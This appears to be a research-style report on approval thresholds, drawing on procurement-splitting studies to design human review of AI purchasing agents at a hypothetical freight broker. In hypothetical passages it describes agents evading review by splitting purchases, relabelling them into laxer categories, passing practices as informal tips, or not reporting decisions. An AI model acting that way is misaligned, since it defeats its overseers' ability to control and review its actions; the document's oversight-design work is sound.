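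A rule published in the Federal Register (2025) raised the threshold from $250,000 to $350,000. The GSA, the US government's central purchasing agency, says the change took effect that October, when the limit for micro-purchases, the smallest category, also rose from $10,000 to $15,000.

### What counts as one purchase

Under Part 13 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing, officials may not "break down requirements aggregating more than the simplified acquisition threshold". The ban applies to splitting done "merely to permit use of simplified acquisition procedures" (quoted in Carril). A requirement is a need, so an office that needs 300 laptops has one requirement even if it places three orders.

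The US government began rewriting this regulation in 2025. Agencies first adopt the new text through temporary departures from the old rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*. The new Part 13, published in *FAR Overhaul*, applies only when no commercial product or service meets the need. The ban on splitting used to be in section 13.003, but the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 13 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) has no section with that number. Officials therefore need to check the text their own agency has adopted, because the old wording may no longer apply.

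EU procurement thresholds vary by buyer and type of purchase. For 2026 and 2027, TED, the EU's website for public tenders, lists thresholds of €140,000 for supplies and services bought by central government, €216,000 for those bought by local and regional bodies, and €5,404,000 for public works. The European Commission revises the thresholds every two years and lowered them slightly for this period.

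Article 5 of EU Directive 2014/24 sets out in detail how to estimate the value of a purchase. The table shows how its rules would apply to the freight broker's haulage if the broker were a public body.

| How the agents arrange the haulage | Value under Article 5 |
|---|---|
| One three-year contract at $50,000 a month | $1.8 million (the full term) |
| A one-year contract with two options to renew for a year | $1.8 million (options count) |
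| A contract with no end date at $50,000 a month | $2.4 million (48 months) |
| A new $150,000 contract every quarter | $600,000 (12 months of similar contracts) |

Quarterly contracts cut the official value by two-thirds, to $600,000, which is still three times the broker's $200,000 limit. Article 5 also requires buyers to add together the values of a project's separate lots. It makes an exception for small lots, such as services worth less than €80,000, if the exempt lots make up no more than 20 per cent of the project's value. Purchases by different offices of one organisation normally count together too, unless an office is independently responsible for its own purchases.

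Under the US wording, whether splitting a purchase is prohibited depends on why the official did it. The European rule, Article 5, prohibits dividing a purchase "with the effect of" avoiding the rules, unless "objective reasons" justify it. The European version suits AI agents better because their intent is hard to establish. But under both systems, the office making the purchase also estimates its value.

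### Finding avoidance in the numbers

Bunching is an unusual number of cases just below a threshold. To measure it, researchers estimate how many contracts would have fallen there without the threshold and compare that with the number that did:

1. They count the contracts in narrow bands of value, called bins.
2. They set aside the bins next to the threshold and fit a smooth curve to the others.
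3. They use the curve to predict how many contracts the bins they set aside would normally contain.
4. They subtract the prediction from the actual count.

Suppose the broker's officers do this for a year of contracts around the $200,000 limit.

| Contract value | Expected | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $170,000–$180,000 | 44 | 45 | +1 |
| $180,000–$190,000 | 42 | 58 | +16 |
| $190,000–$200,000 | 40 | 90 | +50 |
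| $200,000–$210,000 | 38 | 10 | −28 |
| $210,000–$220,000 | 36 | 24 | −12 |
| $220,000–$230,000 | 34 | 33 | −1 |

The two bins just below the limit hold 66 more contracts than expected. To compare thresholds of different sizes, researchers often divide the excess by the average expected count in those bins. Here that average is 41, so the excess is about 1.6 times the number of contracts expected in one bin.

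The two bins just above the limit hold 40 fewer contracts than expected. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) distinguishes two ways to produce this pattern. In contract shifting, an official lowers a contract's value, and the number of contracts stays the same. In contract splitting, the official divides the contract, and the number rises. At the broker, shifting could explain 40 of the 66 extra contracts. The other 26 could be the halves of 13 contracts worth about $380,000 each, in which case the officers should also find 13 fewer contracts than expected around that value.

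Contract counts alone can't distinguish splitting from other responses to the threshold. Carril gives the example of an office that divides a $120,000 purchase into contracts of $100,000 and $20,000. Near the threshold this looks the same as shifting, and the $20,000 contract is easy to overlook among many others of that size. Some contracts may also be missing from above the limit because offices found the approval too much trouble and didn't make the purchase.

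The curve can mislead because $200,000 is a round number, and people like round numbers. Carril found spikes in the number of US contracts at multiples of $5,000 and $10,000, even far from any threshold. Researchers therefore prefer to study a threshold that a government has introduced or moved, because a spike that appears or moves with the threshold is unlikely to come from a preference for round numbers.

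### Favoured suppliers in the Czech Republic and Hungary

In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) studied a Czech reform of this kind. From July 2006, officials could invite at least five firms of their choice to bid on contracts below new value thresholds, instead of opening the competition to everyone. Contracts then bunched just below the thresholds, most strongly in construction and services.

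An earlier draft, Palguta and Pertold's *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), gives more detail, though its figures may differ from the published ones. It covers more than 45,000 contracts awarded between 2005 and 2010. After the reform there were 581 more construction contracts than expected just below the threshold, 501 more for services and 282 more for goods. These extra contracts make up about 11 per cent of all contracts awarded by the new procedure. The construction spike stayed at the threshold while building costs rose, so it did not simply reflect a popular project size.

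Czech law at the time let companies issue shares that belonged to whoever held the certificate, with no register of owners, so an official could secretly own part of a firm and award it a contract. After the reform, the chance that an anonymously owned firm won a construction contract just below the threshold roughly tripled, a rise of about 3 percentage points. These firms' final prices just below the threshold were also higher than those of firms with traceable owners, by 8.9 per cent of the official estimate in construction and 6.3 per cent in services. Palguta and Pertold found no such difference for goods.

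Hidden ownership is unlikely to make a building better, so the higher prices suggest corruption in some of these contracts. But most contracts just below the threshold went to firms with known owners, and Palguta and Pertold accept that some officials may only have wanted a quicker procedure. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) has since examined Czech construction contracts around threshold changes in 2012 and 2016, using data on firms' political ties and productivity.

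Hungary introduced a similar threshold of 25 million forints (about $90,000) in 2011. Agencies could invite as few as three firms to bid on contracts below it. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that officials adjusted contract values to avoid open auctions, and that the freedom to choose bidders raised prices and led to less productive suppliers winning contracts.

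The 2017 draft of this research, Szucs's *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, uses about 51,000 contracts from 2009 to 2014. Firms that won contracts just below the threshold were about 32 per cent less productive than those that won contracts just above it, and prices relative to the official estimate were 9 per cent higher. Much of the productivity gap arose because the agencies that avoided auctions tended to pick weaker firms anyway. After allowing for this, Szucs estimated that discretion raised prices by 6 to 8 per cent and lowered suppliers' productivity by 10 to 12 per cent. Agencies were also willing to shrink a contract much further to avoid an auction when a politically connected firm was bidding, which suggests that favouritism was one of their motives.

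### Better results with less oversight in the United States

Carril's study of US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016 suggests the opposite. When the simplified acquisition threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in fiscal 2011, the spike moved with it, although spikes were visible at both the old and new thresholds during the first year.

Carril doubts that splitting explains much of the bunching. The spike looked almost the same among offices that had bought only once from a given supplier that year, and among those that had bought a given product only once. If offices had been splitting purchases, the higher threshold should also have reduced the number of contracts, because offices would have had less need to split. Instead it added about 4,000 contracts a year, and total spending rose by more than $500 million. Officials had apparently been trimming some purchases and giving up others.

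Contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 also had better outcomes once the simplified procedure covered them. Cost overruns fell by 32 per cent on average, delays by 7 per cent and later modifications by 7.5 per cent. When Carril combined five such measures into one index, the improvement was statistically significant but small, at about 0.03 standard deviations. The mix of contracts in this range had also changed, though Carril argues this probably does not explain the improvement.

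Ivars and Olave Cruz studied about 120,000 national government contracts in Colombia from 2018 to March 2024. Officials must hold an auction for every purchase in the study, so crossing a threshold only makes the auction more complicated. Contracts still bunched below both of the country's thresholds. To find splitting directly, Ivars and Olave Cruz searched for contracts of the same type from the same office that were no more than a week apart and had similar values and durations. Officials seemed to avoid the lower threshold mainly by shifting and the higher one mainly by splitting. However, the search would have missed purchases that officials split over several months or into unequal parts. Around the lower threshold, avoidance had no clear effect on the number of bidders, the length of contracts or how often the same firms won.

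### Whether to raise or lower the limit

These studies disagree less than they seem to. The Czech and Hungarian researchers looked at prices, ownership and political connections. Carril mostly measured what happened after the contract was signed, so his results do not rule out that some US officials overpaid from the start.

The advice also depends on how much a government can trust its buyers. Carril estimates that officials who share their agency's aims handle over 82 per cent of US purchases, and that the best threshold is $345,000. In a draft paper, Szucs recommends lowering Hungary's threshold to between a quarter and a third of its actual level. The current US threshold of $350,000 is close to Carril's figure, but he used data from before 2011, so after inflation it is probably still lower than he recommends. In Carril's model, raising the limit saves paperwork but lets corrupt or careless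 officials overpay on more contracts. In Szucs's model, a limit below about 15 million forints raises average productivity, because agencies that want to avoid an auction have to shrink their least efficient contracts. With a higher limit, the harm from choosing weaker suppliers outweighs this gain.

Mergers show how a higher threshold can harm outsiders. US companies must notify the competition authorities before completing deals above a certain value, whether or not shareholders have to vote. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40 per cent more deals than expected just below the notification thresholds. Product prices and profit margins rose afterwards at the buyers and their competitors. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that after the threshold was raised to $50 million in 2001, mergers between competitors became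 more common among the newly exempt deals. The higher threshold had removed the check that deterred these companies, so they did not have to disguise anything.

The evidence supports testing a limit in an AI-staffed organisation instead of copying one. The broker could raise the limit on a few routes for six months, then compare losses and prices there with those on similar routes. It should count costs to customers and hauliers as well as its own, since the merger studies found harm mainly to people outside the deal.

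### Designs that make splitting less rewarding

Article 5 values a purchase by the need it meets, which removes the simplest gain from splitting but doesn't stop officials from understating the value. Czech law already required one estimate for a whole project, and contracts still bunched. The final cost often differs from the estimate even when no one is trying to avoid the rules. In Colombia, it was higher in 13 per cent of contracts awarded by the simplest type of auction and in 30 per cent of those awarded by the next simplest. The broker's payment system should therefore keep a running total for each need and hold any payment that would take the total over $200,000 without approval.

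Ivars and Olave Cruz suggest another approach, based on a theoretical model. If even the simplest procedure has some cost, an official who splits a contract incurs it for every piece. In their model, this pushes officials from splitting towards shifting, which does less harm when the threshold is high. However, honest buyers incur the cost too.

Palguta and Pertold propose that inspectors with few staff measure bunching first and then examine prices and winners where it is large. The broker could make the same counts for each of its agents every month. But *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2017), as cited by Szucs, found that rigorous audits made officials more likely to choose procedures with more discretion. One possible reason is that a formal procedure has more steps in which an auditor can find a mistake. An audit of the broker should therefore examine small contracts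 as closely as large ones.

Random checks below the limit also make splitting riskier, because each extra contract is another chance of being caught. If officers check 5 per cent of small contracts, an agent that splits $380,000 into two contracts has about a 10 per cent chance of having at least one checked. With ten contracts, the chance is about 40 per cent. The officer has to see related contracts alongside the one selected, or each will look harmless. If the broker signs 3,000 small contracts a year, 150 checks at $100 each would cost $15,000. None of the procurement studies above tested random checks, so the case for them here rests on this arithmetic.

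Requirements can also rise gradually, so that officials gain less by keeping a contract below any one value. Adding a few thresholds does not achieve this if each one still brings a large jump in effort, as Colombia's two spikes show. A smoother method is to make the chance of review before signing proportional to the contract's value, reaching 100 per cent at $200,000. A $150,000 contract would then have a 75 per cent chance of review, and a $30,000 contract a 15 per cent chance.

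Under a single limit of $200,000, agents can avoid review by splitting a $300,000 purchase into two equal contracts. Under proportional review, the chance that both contracts escape is only about 6 per cent. If the agents split the purchase into ten equal contracts, the chance that all ten escape is about 20 per cent, and further splitting never raises it above about 22 per cent. A program that the agents cannot influence should select the contracts for review. The selection should apply to the underlying need, so that an agent cannot escape review by cancelling a selected contract and issuing a new one.

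If the broker's contracts below the limit total $100 million a year, proportional review would require officers to check about 500 of them, at a total cost of $50,000. Under the earlier assumptions, a review pays for itself only when the possible loss reaches $200,000, so most of these reviews would cost more than they saved by catching mistakes. They would be worthwhile only if they discouraged enough splitting, so the broker should first measure how much its contracts bunch just below the limit.

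## What counts as one decision when software agents act

A purchasing official can usually treat a contract as one decision, but an agent's work has no such natural unit. The coding agents in *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset from the software site GitHub, averaged 46 tool calls per session, and more than three-quarters of the calls only handled files or ran commands. Anthropic sees the requests that other firms' agents send to its models but cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same session.

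Even the number of steps in a task depends on what counts as a step. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) compares three models on 151 tasks that all three solved. Terra made the most tool calls, averaging 18.1 per task, but grouped them into 9.7 rounds of output. Astra averaged 14.7 calls in 15.8 rounds. The third model averaged fewer than 15 of either. A rule requiring a check after 15 steps would, on average, stop only Terra if steps meant tool calls and only Astra if they meant rounds.

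The step that matters may also look trivial. An agent can drop incomplete records from an analysis with one line of code, changing which people the results describe. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could read the record of a coding session and identify the choice the user later objected to. The best of eight models scored about 52 per cent, even with a tool that organised the evidence.

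### Four possible units

Suppose the freight broker sets its limit at $500,000, its auditor's materiality figure. Its agents then buy $600,000 of lorry space for the Christmas season in six orders of $100,000.

| Unit | Amount tested against $500,000 | Does an officer review the purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Each order | No |
| Plan | Everything an agent proposes to do for one task | Yes if one agent plans all six orders, no if six agents plan one each |
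| Commitment to an outside party | Everything the broker owes under one agreement | Yes if one agreement covers all six orders, no if there are six agreements |
| Standing policy | Everything agents may buy under one instruction | Yes, before the first order, if the instruction allows $600,000 or more |

Single actions are the easiest unit to check, but checking them one at a time misses this purchase however the agents arrange it. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, argue for checking the whole plan, because an agent chooses its own steps. To write a report from company records, it might work on the firm's own computers or send the records to an outside service. A person who approves each call may never notice that the agent could have kept the records inside the firm. But a plan covers only the work of the agents that share it, and Wei and Xiong point out that two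 agents that are each allowed one purchase will make two.

A commitment is the same however the agents divide their work, because the haulier ends up with a signed order in every case. The quotes and drafts that come before the order need no approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly requires fresh approval for payments, external messages, deletions, permission changes and software releases. The broker would need to add a minimum size for commitments that need approval, as it does for irreversible actions.

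With a standing policy, one approval can cover thousands of actions. An officer might let agents buy lorry space whenever forecast demand exceeds booked capacity by 10 per cent. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that an agent may store the instruction without its purpose, and keep following it after the person who gave it has moved on. A policy therefore needs a spending ceiling and an expiry date.

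People may also be reluctant to decide in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Some participants reviewed each action as it came up. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and the share of the seven they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions referred back to them. The result is therefore weak evidence about policies that settle decisions beforehand. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-setting group alone, so the groups may have differed.

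Organisations also need to define what a refusal covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. If an officer refuses the $600,000 purchase because demand looks weak, the agents should not propose a $400,000 version the next day.

Commitments seem the best unit for counting decisions, provided the broker can add related ones together. Plans are more useful for explaining to an officer what the commitments are for.

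### Approving plans and approving actions

Users of the programming agent Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People may well read plans more carefully, but the difference in rejection rates does not prove that approving plans is safer.

Users can object to any step in a plan. If they objected to 3 per cent of steps, independently of one another, they would reject a 16-step plan 39 per cent of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.39) without reading any step more carefully. Many objections have nothing to do with harm. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) studied 16 developers reviewing plans, and 20 of the 54 points they raised in the ordinary planning mode concerned the plan's presentation or the running of the session. The catch rate,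 the share of harmful plans or actions that users reject, is what matters for safety, and nobody can work it out from a rejection rate without knowing how many of the plans and actions were harmful.

Plan review can be shallow as well. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, of whom six skimmed plans or limited the time they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. The researchers then built a tool that displays a plan's assumptions and lets reviewers comment on each part. Developers who used it were more willing to let the agent proceed, but did not score significantly better on a quiz about the plan and the software. The study had only 16 developers, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

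The agent may then depart from the plan. Felder and colleagues traced 18 requirements that developers had added to ordinary plans and found that the agents failed to carry out seven. With the new tool, the agents failed to carry out two of 33, though the two sets of requirements were not alike. Planning also does not always help. In *From Plan to Action* (2026), Liu, Dehghan and colleagues examined 21,120 runs by coding agents and found that a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), involving users in the planning sometimes lowered the quality of the plan.

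A person who approves a general plan also can't catch a mistake in one detail, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes. An officer might approve the lorry purchase without knowing that an agent will enter the wrong bank account. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that a person preview the plan before consequential work begins and also confirm any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. At the broker, an officer could approve the $600,000 plan, and the payment system could hold any order that departed from the approved hauliers, amounts or dates.

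### Crossing a limit without meaning to

Agents could place the six orders without trying to avoid approval. Six agents, each responsible for one region, might use the same forecast of a busy December and each sensibly order $100,000 of lorry space, with no information about the $600,000 total.

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a firm with fifty purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000. The firm could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses. An alert about rising prices then made buying attractive to all the agents at once. Every order was within its agent's limit, but the firm's exposure exceeded $250,000 in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount. Exposure stayed within the firm's tolerance with ten agents but reached 48 times the tolerated amount with a thousand.

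These figures depend on invented prices and probabilities, but there is some evidence that agents act alike. Mohammadi also analysed 38,452 records of agents taking public tests. When several agents faced the same task, their external actions, such as payments or deletions, depended mainly on the task rather than the agent. An AI-staffed firm that runs many copies of one model should therefore expect them to respond to the same news in the same way, and check their combined spending against a limit.

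### Ways of joining actions

Courts and procurement officials have their own tests for adding transactions together. The broker has four simple options.

| Orders count together if they share | Catches the six orders if | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A purpose | Someone recognises that all six meet the same need | Two needs that sound alike |
| A counterparty | All six go to one haulier | Separate deals with a large haulier |
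| An originating instruction | One instruction led to all six | Everything done under a broad instruction, such as "run the depot" |
| A period of time | All six fall within the period | Unrelated purchases in a busy month |

Counting all actions that come from the same instruction as one decision suits agents that delegate work. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent and all its sub-agents draw on one budget, and a request that the budget can't support goes to the owner. This rule would not have caught the six regional agents, because each was following its own instruction.

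A running total over a period catches them without anyone having to judge purposes. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, gives a rule of this kind for a team's spending over 24 hours. In general form, an order needs approval if:

S + a > T

Here S is the amount that all agents together have committed during the period without approval, a is the amount of the new order and T is the limit. The table applies this to the six orders and two unrelated purchases over 30 days. An officer approves each paused order, and approved orders no longer count towards S.

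| Day | Purchase | S + a, all purchases | S + a, lorry space only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lorry space, $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | Lorry space, $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 4 | Software, $180,000 | $380,000 | – |
| 8 | Lorry space, $100,000 | $480,000 | $300,000 |
| 9 | Office repairs, $60,000 | $540,000: pause | – |
| 12 | Lorry space, $100,000 | $580,000: pause | $400,000 |
| 15 | Lorry space, $100,000 | $580,000: pause | $500,000 |
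| 18 | Lorry space, $100,000 | $580,000: pause | $600,000: pause |

Both totals would send the purchase for approval, but the total for all purchases would hold up an office repair before it reaches the purchase. If the broker signs 3,000 small contracts a year worth $100 million, it commits $400,000 every working day. The total for all purchases would then reach the limit on the second day, and nearly every later contract would need approval, at a cost of almost $300,000 a year. The broker should keep a separate total for each kind of need, and officers, not agents, should assign purchases to these totals.

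The narrower total flags the purchase only after the agents have signed for $500,000. To prevent this, an agent that plans several orders should reserve the full amount before placing the first. The broker would also need a period longer than 30 days if the agents ordered once a week, because no 30-day period would contain more than five orders.

The total must also be current. In Peng's example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each ask to spend one more. Both requests pass the check because neither payment has gone through yet, and the team spends 11. A slow human review makes this more likely, since other agents can use up the allowance while the officer decides. The system should reserve the money during the review or repeat the check afterwards. Some designs do not keep a total. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing authority between agents, sets a spending ceiling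 for each delegated task but leaves tracking combined spending to whoever runs the agents.

Running totals can also hold up ordinary business. Mohammadi's version allowed all the routine purchases before the price alert but only 14 per cent of those during the rush, and then blocked routine work until the next period. Letting an authority approve up to 50 extra purchases per period restored 93 per cent of the later work. Counting the likely unrecoverable loss instead of the price let the agents do 1.8 times as much business at the same level of safety, because a refundable booking then used up little of the budget. But when the simulation underestimated those losses by half, the firm exceeded its tolerance in 32 per cent of runs without any warning, whereas overestimates at least cause delays that people notice.

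### When the agents do nothing

All these rules start from something an agent does, so they miss omissions such as an unpaid insurance premium. Suppose the broker has a fixed-price haulage contract that saves it $50,000 a month compared with market rates. If the agents let the contract lapse, the broker pays $600,000 more for haulage over the next year.

A rule can't treat every omission as a decision, because at any moment there are countless things the agents are not doing. But it can cover failures to act by a known deadline. The broker's software could list the end date of each contract, licence and insurance policy. If the agents have not renewed one 30 days before it ends, and the possible loss is above the limit, the software could ask an officer whether to renew it.

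If an agent notices that a refrigeration unit is failing and tells nobody, there is no dated report of the fault, and the officers can find out only from another source, such as the temperature sensor or a customer's complaint. A separate program should compare those sources with the faults the agents have reported.

An approved plan also helps reveal omissions, because it lists what should have happened. In one run that Felder and colleagues studied, the agent's work passed every test of the requested feature, although the agent had stopped halfway and never made the planned changes to the website and mobile app. The researchers found the gap by comparing the finished work with the plan.

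### Thousands of small choices

Drift is harder to catch because an officer who reviewed any single load would have no reason to refuse it. Suppose the broker arranges 100,000 loads a year at about $2,000 each, and small hauliers carry 40 per cent of them. The agents slightly favour large hauliers, which answer faster, so the small hauliers' share falls by one percentage point a month, or about 80 of 8,300 loads. After two years the share is 16 per cent, many small hauliers have closed, and the broker depends on a few large ones that can raise their prices.

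*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes this kind of harm as a pattern over time, which depends on what people and systems repeat or omit and on how earlier actions change later decisions. An approval trigger can still catch some drift if it applies to a total. The broker could require a review whenever the small hauliers' share moves five points from the level that officers last approved, which here would take about five months. The officers would then have to review the agents' policy for choosing hauliers, because refusing the next load would change nothing.

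Such a trigger works only for quantities that someone thought to measure, and a few good figures can be misleading. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI models ran 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Four of the five models did worse than a simple rule-based program, and improvements in individual measures often did not increase the business's overall growth because stock and restocking costs used up the gains. An officer who watched only sales could have thought the business was doing well.

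Approval triggers therefore can't deal with drift by themselves. People also need to review the whole business at fixed intervals, including its customers, suppliers, staff, prices and complaints as well as its profits. They should compare these with a fixed starting year, because a three-point fall since the last quarter looks minor even when the total fall since the start is 24 points. Standing policies should expire at these reviews unless an officer renews them. If each of the broker's four officers spent two days a quarter on this, it would take about 3 per cent of their working time.

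## Fixed rules or judgement: how the trigger is written

The freight broker's owners could tell its agents to stop before signing any contract above $200,000, or before signing any "significant" contract. Lawyers call the first instruction a rule, because its threshold is set in advance, and the second a standard, because someone has to judge each case. The difference is one of degree, since someone applying the rule still has to work out what a contract is worth, and the standard starts to resemble a rule once the officers have decided a few dozen cases.

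### Where each kind goes wrong

*Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (Kennedy, 1976) illustrates the trade-off with the age of majority. If lawmakers set the age at 21 to stop people from making binding contracts before they are mature enough to choose freely, the rule excludes some mature 19-year-olds and admits some immature 25-year-olds. Lawyers call these errors over-inclusion and under-inclusion, and in an approval rule they correspond to false alarms and misses. A judge could instead assess each person's maturity, but a biased judge could then decide on other grounds, and nobody would know beforehand whether a contract was binding.

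The certainty of a fixed rule also helps evaders, because they know exactly where the limit is. Kennedy describes the "bad man" who can "walk the line", keeping just inside a rule while defeating its purpose. An agent that has to refer "significant" contracts doesn't know exactly where the limit is and may stay well short of it.

Kennedy gives three familiar replies in favour of rules, and all of them carry over to agents:

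- A vague standard discourages good conduct as well as bad. If the broker penalises agents for every significant decision they fail to refer, they will probably refer almost everything.
- People may ignore a severe penalty that rarely follows. If the officers seldom check what "significant" meant in practice, a modest limit that software always enforces will control the agents better.
- A clear rule warns possible victims to protect themselves. A haulier who knows that only an officer can sign above $200,000 can ask to see the officer's signature.

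Writing many narrow rules reduces the number of cases wrongly included or left out, but it creates disputes about which rule applies. Kennedy's example of such rules is a country with different ages for voting, drinking, driving and marrying. If the broker had separate limits for haulage, storage and equipment, an agent could describe a purchase as belonging to whichever category was furthest from its limit.

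Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, suggests accepting that officials and citizens may sometimes relax a strict rule. For instance, an officer at the broker could waive approval for a harmless $250,000 renewal and record the reason. The agents should not have this power, because they would be relaxing a limit on themselves.

### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as an economic one. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out the answers beforehand. Standards usually cost more to apply, because someone has to work out the answer each time. Let F be the cost of writing the trigger and a the cost of applying it once. The two kinds cost the same in total when the number of decisions is:

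n = (F_rule − F_standard) / (a_standard − a_rule)

Suppose the broker would pay $50,000 to write a detailed rule and $5,000 to write a standard. Applying the standard takes $46 of someone's time each time, and applying the rule costs $1. Then n = 45,000 / 45 = 1,000. These figures cover deciding whether a decision needs approval, but not the review itself.

| Decisions tested | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
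|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50,010 | $5,460 |
| 1,000 | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| 10,000 | $60,000 | $465,000 |

With 3,000 small contracts a year, the broker would recover the cost of the rule in four months. It might sell a division once in ten years, so a detailed rule for such sales would never pay for itself.

If an AI model can apply the standard for two cents and ordinary code can apply the rule for almost nothing, n rises to 2.25 million. A standard is then cheaper for the broker's contracts, which would take 750 years to reach that number, but a rule is still cheaper for its 100,000 daily actions, which would reach it in about 23 days. AI may also make rules cheaper to write. If the rule cost $6,000, n would fall to 50,000, or half a day's actions.

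The formula leaves out the cost of mistakes. If the rule's errors cost $20 more per decision than the standard's, the saving from each use falls from $45 to $25 and n rises from 1,000 to 1,800. If they cost $45 more, the saving falls to zero and the rule never pays for itself.

Kaplow also separates the question of when a law gets its content from the question of how detailed it is, which people tend to confuse. A rule can be as detailed as needed. The broker could have a different limit for each haulier, adjusted weekly for its insurance and accident record, and this would still be a rule. Much of the over- and under-inclusion that people blame on rules comes from keeping them simple enough for a clerk to remember. Software can apply more complicated rules, but the officers still need to understand the rules they are responsible for.

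A standard lets a regulator learn from what firms do before it sets a requirement, an advantage that Kaplow's cost comparison leaves out. In the model in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014), the regulator does not know how expensive compliance is, but it can infer this from firms' behaviour and set a more suitable requirement. However, a firm that is large relative to the market will act strategically to influence the requirement, which it cannot do under a rule. The agents at an AI-staffed firm have the same opportunity under a standard, because officers might judge what is significant by the agents' recent practice.

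### Numbers combined with judgement

Most working triggers combine fixed rules with judgement. *Surveying the "Forms of Doctrine" on the Bright Line Balancing Test Continuum* finds many such hybrids in court decisions, including exceptions, escape hatches and tests that list factors to weigh.

The US government combines a fixed threshold with judgement to choose which new regulations the White House reviews. Under Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, federal agencies must send "significant" regulatory actions to a White House office, OIRA, before publishing them. An action is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. President Biden raised this threshold to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump reversed the change in January 2025. As with the SEC staff's approach to materiality, an action below the threshold can still be significant if, among other things,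 it may materially harm jobs, the environment or public health, conflict with another agency's work, or raise novel legal or policy issues.

The order also lets the reviewer overrule an agency's judgement of what is significant. Each agency lists its planned actions and marks those it considers significant. OIRA then has ten working days to call in any that the agency left unmarked. This protects against wrong labels, but much less against actions that never appear on the list. Jennifer Nou's *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* (2013) describes how agencies can make review harder for the White House, for example by issuing informal guidance instead of a regulation. The broker's agents could likewise pass a new practice to one another as a tip rather than propose it as a policy. The officers therefore need to be able to call in anything from the firm's logs, including matters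 the agents did not list.

The table shows four kinds of hybrid as the broker might write them.

| Form | Example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Number plus open factors | A possible loss above $200,000, or any new kind of legal risk | Someone has to notice that the risk is new |
| Presumption | Dropping a regular haulier needs approval unless an officer records why not | Exceptions become routine |
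| Safe harbour | Bookings under $5,000 with an approved haulier never need approval | Agents split purchases to fit inside it |
| List with a catch-all | Dismissals, loans, lawsuits and "anything of similar weight" | An agent reads the last phrase narrowly |

A safe harbour suits an AI-staffed firm particularly well because it removes most routine actions before anyone has to exercise judgement. Company law's test for keeping 25 per cent of a business is one example. A trigger can include both a safe harbour for common cases and a catch-all for cases the drafters failed to foresee.

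### Who applies the trigger

If the agent decides whether its own decisions meet the trigger, the trigger's wording matters less because the agent then chooses which decisions people see, as with materiality.

Honest agents have this problem too. Suppose an agent misreads a certificate and believes that a haulier is insured. The mistake that makes the contract dangerous also makes the agent confident that it is safe. The agent will therefore fail most often to refer the decisions that most need human approval.

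*VeriOS* (2025) describes three systems in which people can step in while an agent operates a computer. CowPilot leaves people to decide when to do so. OS-Kairos has the agent attach a confidence score to each action and calls a person when the score is low. GEM calls a person when it detects an unfamiliar situation. The OS-Kairos trigger combines a fixed rule with judgement, because it applies a numerical threshold to a score that the agent produces.

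The same is true of the confidence test in the compound rule from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. The rule also has tests for whether an action is on a list of irreversible actions or over budget. Code can check the list and the budget without trusting the agent, provided the cost comes from the payment system. An action that fails any one test goes to a person, so a harmful action escapes review only if it passes all three. If the tests separately missed 40, 50 and 70 per cent of harmful actions, and their misses were independent, together they would miss 14 per cent. But false alarms add up, so if the tests wrongly stopped 2, 3 and 1 per cent of harmless actions, together they would stop nearly 6 per cent, or almost 6,000 of the broker's actions every day.

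| Who applies the trigger | What it can test | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Anything the agent knows | A mistaken or evasive agent reports nothing |
| Fixed code | Prices, dates, recipients, file locations | It misses whatever nobody turned into a number or a list |
| A separate model | Meaning and context | It misreads, gives inconsistent answers or accepts a false description |
| A person | Anything the person has time to investigate | Most decisions go unexamined |

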